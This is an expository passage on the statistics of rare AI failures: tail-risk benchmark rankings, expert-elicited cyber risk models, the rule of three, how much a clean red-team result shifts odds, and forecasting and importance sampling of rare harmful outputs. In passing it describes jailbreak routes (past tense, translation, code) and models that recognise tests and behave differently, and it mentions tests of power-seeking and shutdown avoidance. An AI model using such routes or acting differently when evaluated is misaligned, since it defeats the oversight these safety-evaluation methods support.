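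### Ranking models by their worst results

Testers can account for the size of errors without estimating the shape of the tail. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) adapted a method investors use to compare portfolios. For each model, they calculated the tail value at risk, which is the average of its worst results, such as the worst 5%. One model is clearly better than another if its average is at least as good whatever percentage is chosen. Few pairs of real models meet this condition exactly, so the researchers ranked models by how far they departed from it.

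One study compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic measures of quality into one score for each answer. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last in the other rankings. Win rates have the same weakness as pass rates, because a narrow defeat counts as much as a terrible answer.

Flan-T5 also did badly in a ranking that compared the models' whole distributions of scores without giving extra weight to the worst scores. Taking the size of differences into account seems enough to explain much of its fall. In a second experiment, on toxicity, this ranking and the risk-averse one mostly put the five models in the same order.

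This approach improves on a pass rate if the sample includes the severe failures. The true average loss in the worst 1% of uses is 1 for model A and 101 for model B. But in 99.5% of tests with 500 items, the worst five results would look alike for both models. The method also relies on statistical proofs that assume the scores have fixed upper and lower limits. This assumption is reasonable for automatic measures of quality, but less so for losses whose upper limit is far above anything in the data.

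### Using scores to estimate risk

The second premise of the case against benchmarks is that trust in a system concerns the total harm it may do in use. Defenders of benchmarks can best reply by accepting this premise but denying that a score has to measure harm by itself. A score can be one part of a calculation that takes the number of people exposed and the harm from each failure from other sources. A pass rate would then be like a car's braking distance, which doesn't measure deaths but can help someone estimate them.

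Yu and colleagues roughly estimated the liability of a medium-sized platform by combining benchmark failure rates with data on how often users make harmful requests and how much the resulting harm might cost. The estimate was around $10,000 a year under typical assumptions about severity. They also found that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk after allowing for how common each kind of request is.

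SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed the idea further for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with a scenario in which criminals send deceptive emails to break into a large company, then install malware and steal data or money. They divided the scenario into six parts, from the number of criminal groups to the damage done by a successful attack, and studied one part, the chance that a group succeeds in creating and installing the malware.

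The researchers linked a criminal group's chance of success to Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five tasks with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to imagine that it was the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve, then to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help. The experts first answered alone, then revised their estimates after discussing their reasons.

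The researchers told the experts to start from a 25% chance without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts' estimates averaged 30% to 35% with the models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two participants because of misunderstandings. The rest disagreed widely. The study didn't estimate the damage, and it is better evidence that the method is workable than that the percentages are right.

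*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to complete the calculation. For each scenario, analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They first make these estimates for attackers without AI, then ask experts how a given benchmark result would change them. The experts provide a most likely value and a range for every quantity. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

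The result can be a statement such as "there is a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". This turns an open-ended question about the size of harm into a yes-or-no question about whether it exceeds a limit. The probability of exceeding the limit is defined even if the average damage is infinite, and it can be compared with standards in other industries. Murray and colleagues mention the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

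This reply refutes the claim that a pass rate provides no information about total harm. Suppose a new model raises the chance of the malware step succeeding from 25% to 50%, and nothing else changes. Expected harm doubles, whether the average attack costs $10,000 or $10 million, because the same unknown cost appears in the estimates before and after. As long as the average is finite, a benchmark can provide evidence about relative risk even when losses are heavy-tailed. But the condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet. A model that makes attacks succeed more often might also help criminals attack larger companies and steal more from each.

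Deciding whether the risk is acceptable in absolute terms, though, requires an estimate of the damage. In the pilot study, even the best possible benchmark result raised the chance of success from 25% to at most 65%, a factor of 2.6. For Pareto losses with a fixed minimum, the average loss is 3.5 times as large if α is 1.05 rather than 1.2, and a modest sample of losses could not reliably distinguish the two values. Uncertainty about severity can therefore be greater than the entire effect of the benchmark score on the chance of success.

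Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on actual harms from AI to check their models against. They argue that numbers will at least make mistakes easier to notice. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses do not rise, reviewers will know that something is wrong. This check should work for frequent, moderate losses such as ordinary fraud, but it would work badly when most of the expected damage comes from one attack every few decades, because several years without one would be likely even if the estimate were correct.

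Other researchers have taken the same approach to biological weapons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Luca Righetti, who combined historical studies, expert judgment and forecasting to turn tests of AI capability into estimates of the probability and damage of bioterrorism. The paper also describes a more cautious method that sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood and severity. Its designers consider this more suitable for rare events with little historical data. Broad bands avoid false precision, but a band that covers a tenfold range of harm may be too wide for deciding whether to release a system.

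Experts can also estimate severity directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assign probabilities to levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of a list of AI risks over the next five years. It covered ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, and acknowledges that comparing them involves difficult judgments, such as how many deaths are as bad as the systematic suppression of voters. Asking many experts is a reasonable way to get the severity estimates a risk model needs. But the experts have not observed the catastrophes whose probability they are estimating, so their figures for the highest levels cannot replace measurements of how severe the harms turn out to be.

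## What a clean test result shows about rare failures

Testers can set severity aside by choosing one kind of severe failure and asking only how often it happens. Heavy tails do not distort the answer, but a test for a rare failure usually has a clean result, meaning that no harmful output appears. The harm rate is the probability that one trial produces a harmful output under a stated procedure and scoring rule. It may be well above zero even when the result is clean.

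### The rule of three

The formula for the typical error of a pass rate, √(p(1−p)/n), is no help when a test records no failures, because it gives an error of zero whether the test had ten trials or ten thousand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence limits breaks down in this situation.

Statisticians instead ask how high the harm rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the trials are independent and each has a probability p of harm, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this chance at 5% and solves for p:

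(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After n clean trials, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their own patients has been harmed. After sixty operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 5%.

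"With 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would be clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end up about 95% sure that the rate is below the limit, but someone who already had good evidence that the rate was around one in 10,000 would learn almost nothing from 300 clean trials.

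For Claude Haiku 5.5, which responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the harm rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the limit for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If none of them succeeds, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. A system with that harm rate would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million similar requests. The true number might also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish the two with any confidence.

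### How far a clean result can shift the odds

A limit on the harm rate does not tell anyone how much to change their mind. To work that out, Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the system has a worryingly high harm rate p and another in which the rate is half as high and acceptable. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by the likelihood ratio:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

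Suppose someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely. If the high rate is one in 100, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.07, and the chance that the system has the high rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the high rate is one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to about 44%. At one in 10,000, it falls to 49%. Clean trials are weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a system with the high rate would probably have passed.

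Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds, given the number of trials testers can run. A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety a test can produce, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling for such evidence. Relabelling or combining the same scores afterwards cannot raise it. A more sensitive grader, which also counts borderline outputs, can make a test of the same size more informative, but the test then measures a broader and milder kind of harm, and testers have to extrapolate to estimate the rate of severe harm.

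The formula can also be solved for n, which tells testers before they begin how many clean trials they would need.

| What a clean result achieves | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen less than 5% of the time at this harm rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
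| Shifts the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shifts the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the harm rate is one in 100, AdvBench is large enough for the first three purposes. A clean result would then be substantial evidence, and Kaur argues that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. If the harm rate is one in 100,000, a tenfold shift takes nearly 900 times as many prompts as AdvBench has. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so a perfect score would not be a direct observation of harmless behaviour.

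The strong version of the argument against benchmarks, that a good score should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger, is therefore correct for a failure that happens once in 10,000 trials but wrong for one that happens once in 100.

These figures depend on two assumptions. Kaur assumes that the acceptable system has half the harm rate of the dangerous one. If the acceptable system never produced the harm at all, testers would need about half as many prompts, which is a small reduction compared with a 900-fold shortfall. Kaur also assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. With that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a system is dangerous if the dangerous system's harm rate is below about one in 72,000. The limit may be too low for a large developer, since Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests covered more than 141,000 runs. Ten times as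 many trials would move the boundary to about one in 720,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has a rate below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

The required shift in the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing a dangerous system 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should require a hundredfold shift. The number of prompts needed grows with the logarithm of this ratio, so raising the ratio from 100 to a million only triples the number. Rough guesses about severity therefore matter less here than in an estimate of total harm. But if the expected harm from a bad release were infinite, no number of clean trials would satisfy this rule.

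Showing that one model is safer than another is harder than putting an upper bound on a single model's harm rate. If a developer cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, running AdvBench on both versions would detect the improvement only 23% of the time, according to Kaur's simulations. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per version.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur's most surprising finding is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With the same two hypotheses, exactly one harmful output in n trials multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by:

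Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a model produces harmful outputs at one of two rates, either one in 1,000 or half that. In a test of 520 prompts, exactly one harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30, so the harmful output is the stronger evidence. If the higher rate is instead one in 100,000, one harmful output almost doubles the odds, and a clean result leaves them practically unchanged. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69 divided by the number of prompts, which is one in 750 for 520 prompts. Above that rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence. A test with 100,000 prompts would lower that rate to about seven in a million.

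The finding is correct but easy to misread. If the worse system's harm rate is one in 100, it should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, and the better system two or three. A single harmful output is therefore also evidence for the better system, multiplying the odds in its favour by about 7, compared with 14 for a clean result. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure becomes evidence for the better system at harm rates above about one in 375. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the system only at rates between one in 750 and one in 375.

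The comparison also concerns how often a system fails, which is a different question from whether it can produce working instructions for a weapon at all. One confirmed example nearly settles the second question, but it may remain open after any number of clean trials on a fixed set of prompts.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent trials, but benchmark designers often write variations on a few templates. If a system refuses one request for help with a phishing email, it will probably refuse nine paraphrases too. In the extreme case, where 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and the system treats every member of a family alike, there are only 52 independent trials, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

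Survey statisticians correct for partial overlap by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent prompts, which would suggest a limit near 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is a rough guide for clean results and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies between families. That model gives a limit of about 1.2%, still twice the uncorrected one.

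Developers rarely publish enough to make either correction. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 test cases, which suggests a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response is more useful because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the card. Among nine disclosures from leading developers, the newest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. Anthropic's report on the election test of Haiku 5.5 is better in this respect.

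### From test prompts to real requests

A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a system fails on every request in Swahili and the benchmark contains only English. The system could pass a million prompts and then fail on most of the requests it receives in Kenya. Without an assumption about how the test requests relate to those in use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use.

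To test that assumption, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first by the words that two texts share and then by a language model's numerical representations of their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to users' queries was 0.057 and 0.055, about a third as high.

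Low similarity to users' queries is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because everyday queries range from recipes to tax law and would probably have a low similarity to any narrow set of texts. However, on a separate measure of distance between whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the users' queries. This suggests that a clean result on one might not carry over to the other, even though both are meant to test the same thing.

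Benchmark designers also deliberately depart from ordinary use, because ordinary users seldom ask for anything dangerous. If one real request in 1,000 resembled AdvBench's prompts, a harm rate of 0.57% on those requests would add only about six harmful outputs per million requests. It is more important to compare the benchmark prompts with requests from people who are trying to cause harm. Kaur could not do this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist, and argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks. Attackers have already got round refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or writing it in code. A system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case its results would not show how it behaves in use, even if the prompts were perfectly realistic.

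### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same arithmetic problem in the early 1990s, when computers began to take over control of aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running a single copy would wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

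The two NASA researchers then examined ways around the problem. One was to repair each fault found in testing and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

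Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. With more reliable programs, testers could not check whether failures were independent. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model's refusals, an automatic filter and a human reviewer also assumes that they fail independently.

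AI developers have an advantage over these engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that even extreme reliability is measurable for a system that receives inputs slowly and can be tested quickly, but a popular chatbot receives inputs quickly. If it handles ten million requests a day, limiting a failure to once a year requires a rate of at most one in 3.65 billion requests. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 11 billion trials without a failure, or three years' worth of the chatbot's traffic. A chatbot with more or less traffic would also need three years' worth.

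Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about complex software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that the basic message still held, though faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that checked the answers was trustworthy. AI testers who generate and grade a million prompts by machine have the same worry.

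Littlewood and Strigini claimed that each kind of evidence can demonstrate reliability only up to a limit, which depends on the system and the budget. They objected when readers took this to be a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They also objected to the argument that regulators were right to certify aircraft software without a demonstration of the required reliability because nobody could provide one. They thought regulators should instead admit to limited confidence, and then either openly accept a less demanding target or not allow the system into use.

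### Driverless cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars were no worse on those measures.

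*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism does not affect Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, because they calculated it from the exact formula for a clean record.

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about that far. The company reports over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. These are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study of an earlier 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars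 crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame. This was the only death in the federal data on Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026, which cover only part of the company's record. Even if it were the only death in the whole 270 million miles, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. Waymo would need to drive about 435 million miles in total, with no other deaths,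 to bring the limit down to the human rate. The comparison would still be rough, since the national rate includes motorways and country roads, while Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance.

Kalra and Paddock were therefore right on both points. Waymo could show that it reduced injuries long before it could say much about deaths. It is reasonable to expect that a car with 95% fewer serious crashes also kills fewer people, but this relies on a link between serious and fatal crashes rather than a count of deaths. Waymo also gathered most of this evidence by operating a taxi service, whereas RAND had asked what developers could prove before release. Gathering evidence after release makes sense when each failure harms a few people and the company can stop the cars, as Waymo did in May 2026 when it suspended its motorway service to improve how its cars handled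 construction sites. It would be a poor way to learn about a failure that could harm thousands of people the first time it happened.

### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Large samples are necessary only because testers learn so little from each prompt. A skilled tester who adapts to the system's answers may learn far more from each attempt. Kaur extends the analysis to such methods by replacing the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure draws harmful output from a dangerous system, and q₀, the chance that it draws harmful output from an acceptable one. A clean trial multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

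Suppose a team of experts spends a week attacking a system, and such campaigns break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break the system, the odds that it is dangerous rather than acceptable fall by a factor of nine. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much. Two failed campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729.

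This is the best reply to the pessimistic half of Kaur's results, because the number of prompts is no longer the obstacle. It also means that a high attack success rate doesn't show that a test is good. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns together would provide less evidence than one of the campaigns in the first example. If it succeeded equally often against both, a clean result would provide no evidence.

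Trials are also counted differently. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial must start again with a different person or a fresh random seed, and no shared information. Even then, three teams that have read the same papers on jailbreaks may miss the same weakness, in which case the factor of 729 would be far too high.

Kaur invented the percentages for these campaigns to illustrate the formula. To measure real ones, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous ability or fault, and must record how often the procedure exposes it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the resulting rate. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires systems known to be acceptable.

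Estimating q₁ and q₀ would also take more than a handful of systems. Suppose a campaign succeeds against nine of ten dangerous systems and one of ten acceptable ones. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 55% to nearly 100% for q₁ and from almost zero to 45% for q₀. A clean campaign shifts the odds by a factor of 9 at the observed rates, but by only about 1.25 at the unfavourable ends of both intervals. With fifty systems in each group and the same proportions, the lower factor rises to 3.6.

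The control systems must also resemble the dangerous systems testers hope to catch. A fault that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. If the real system can recognise a test and the control cannot, the measured q₁ will be too high, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

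## Estimating rare failures beyond the test sample

To design a dam that can withstand a thousand-year flood, hydrologists extrapolate from the highest floods on record. If AI testers can do something similar, they may be able to estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to appear in any test. The fourth premise is that the worst events are too rare, or too unlike the test, to appear in the sample. Such estimates would undercut only the part about rarity.

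### How close each query comes to a failure

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. A tester who takes one response per query learns little about such a request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100 with one model and one in a billion with another, and the other queries never produce the behaviour. Testing each query once will nearly always show no failures in either model, but measuring the elicitation probabilities would reveal the difference.

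Small probabilities of this kind seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful one. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another AI model judged which responses were harmful, so some of the increase may come from grading errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if every response were harmless.

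### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues want to forecast how risky the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than testers tried. They assume that the test queries and the later ones are random draws from the same distribution, and proceed in four steps:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
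2. They rank the scores. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest.
3. They fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that only one query in n exceeds. This is their forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a high value falls in a nearly straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. The analogy is loose, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its forecasts are.

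When the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so it is multiplied by 0.75. If that factor stays the same, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about one in 180, the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 50, and the riskiest of a million about one in 18. A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures.

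The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast how risky the worst query would be in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. By contrast, after 900 trials without a harmful response, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the harm rate of about one in 300, which would allow 300 harmful responses in 90,000.

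Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in percentage points was less than two.

Jones and colleagues found that forecasts from a line fitted to the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line's forecasts are somewhat cautious.

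Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes little compute to calculate exactly, but it leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose actions that increased its power or kept it from being switched off. Their predictions in this test were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

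The same forecasts can show how risks that look negligible for a single query add up over many. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%.

None of the forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, because the researchers needed to measure the true answer to check them. A developer forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate a thousand times further than anyone has checked.

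### When the riskiest queries are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, say the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight up to the scale of the deployment and the test includes the riskiest kinds of query. In their example, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion real prompts would include about 100. The line could fit every other prompt perfectly and still underestimate the risk by a wide margin.

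They found underestimates of this kind with real prompts. They took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset's compilers had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries on a topic from a single instruction, which probably made the queries more alike than real prompts are.

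Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group to forecast from and a large group to check against, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. These adjustments could reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The standard version of their method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk.

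In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Especially effective prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the typical error by a factor of about eight. Training that only lowered the risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

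The other results were less striking. For an agent that had to cross a grid with rare traps, the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction to both, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

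This method is promising for rare failures that developers already know about. It resembles Taleb's advice to change an arrangement whose risks are hard to calculate, though it makes losses more predictable instead of capping them. But the training sets contained the rare prompts and traps, so the experiments do not show that the method would help with a kind of failure missing from both the training sets and the test sample.

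Goodhart's law also applies, because a model could learn to get a low risk score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked over 8,000 longer replies from each of their four-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

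### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is another way to estimate how often a rare event happens. It makes the event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for the increase.

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance of rolling five sixes with five fair dice, which is one in 7,776. In 1,000 throws, they have an 88% chance of never seeing it. They could instead use dice loaded to land on six half the time. Five sixes will then come up about once in 32 throws, or about 31 times in 1,000. This result is (1/6)⁵/(1/2)⁵ = 1/243 as likely with fair dice, so they count each success as 1/243. The estimate is 1/32 × 1/243 = 1/7,776, with a typical error of about 18%. Getting the same accuracy from fair dice would take about 250,000 throws.

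The method can also fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose the event is all five dice showing the same number, which can happen in six ways and has a true probability of one in 1,296. With the loaded dice, each of the five ways without sixes comes up on average once in 100,000 throws, so there is about a 95% chance that 1,000 throws will include none of them. The estimate will then be close to one in 7,776, a sixth of the true value, but the 31 or so throws of five sixes will make it look reliable.

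Angell and colleagues apply the method to the random variation in a model's responses. In place of loaded dice, they use an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy does, the estimate from k responses is:

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The estimates closely matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Five hundred responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

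This solves a practical problem for Jones and colleagues, who mostly estimated the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling full responses took so much computation. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller probabilities, including one of 5 in a trillion. But they checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary responses per request, and left out requests for which none of those responses was harmful, so the comparison doesn't test whether the smallest estimates are right. As with the dice, those estimates could be too low if the original model has a way of failing that its altered copy rarely shows.

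The estimated chance of harm also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another AI model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimate often changed by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many people ask the same question in their own words.

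To account for this, Angell and colleagues estimate the range of risks across queries. If a fraction F of queries have an elicitation probability no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. When F is 99.9%, for example, 1,000 queries have about a 63% chance of including at least one above the limit. Estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests were good predictors of the highest risks among the other 70%. But the researchers split the rephrasings at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. This makes the test much easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

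### Reaching the tail in stages

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internal parameters, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use only prompts and replies in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026). They studied replies of at least 20,000 tokens and extremely repetitive replies. Both kinds waste computing power and can be graded by degree, as the researchers' method requires.

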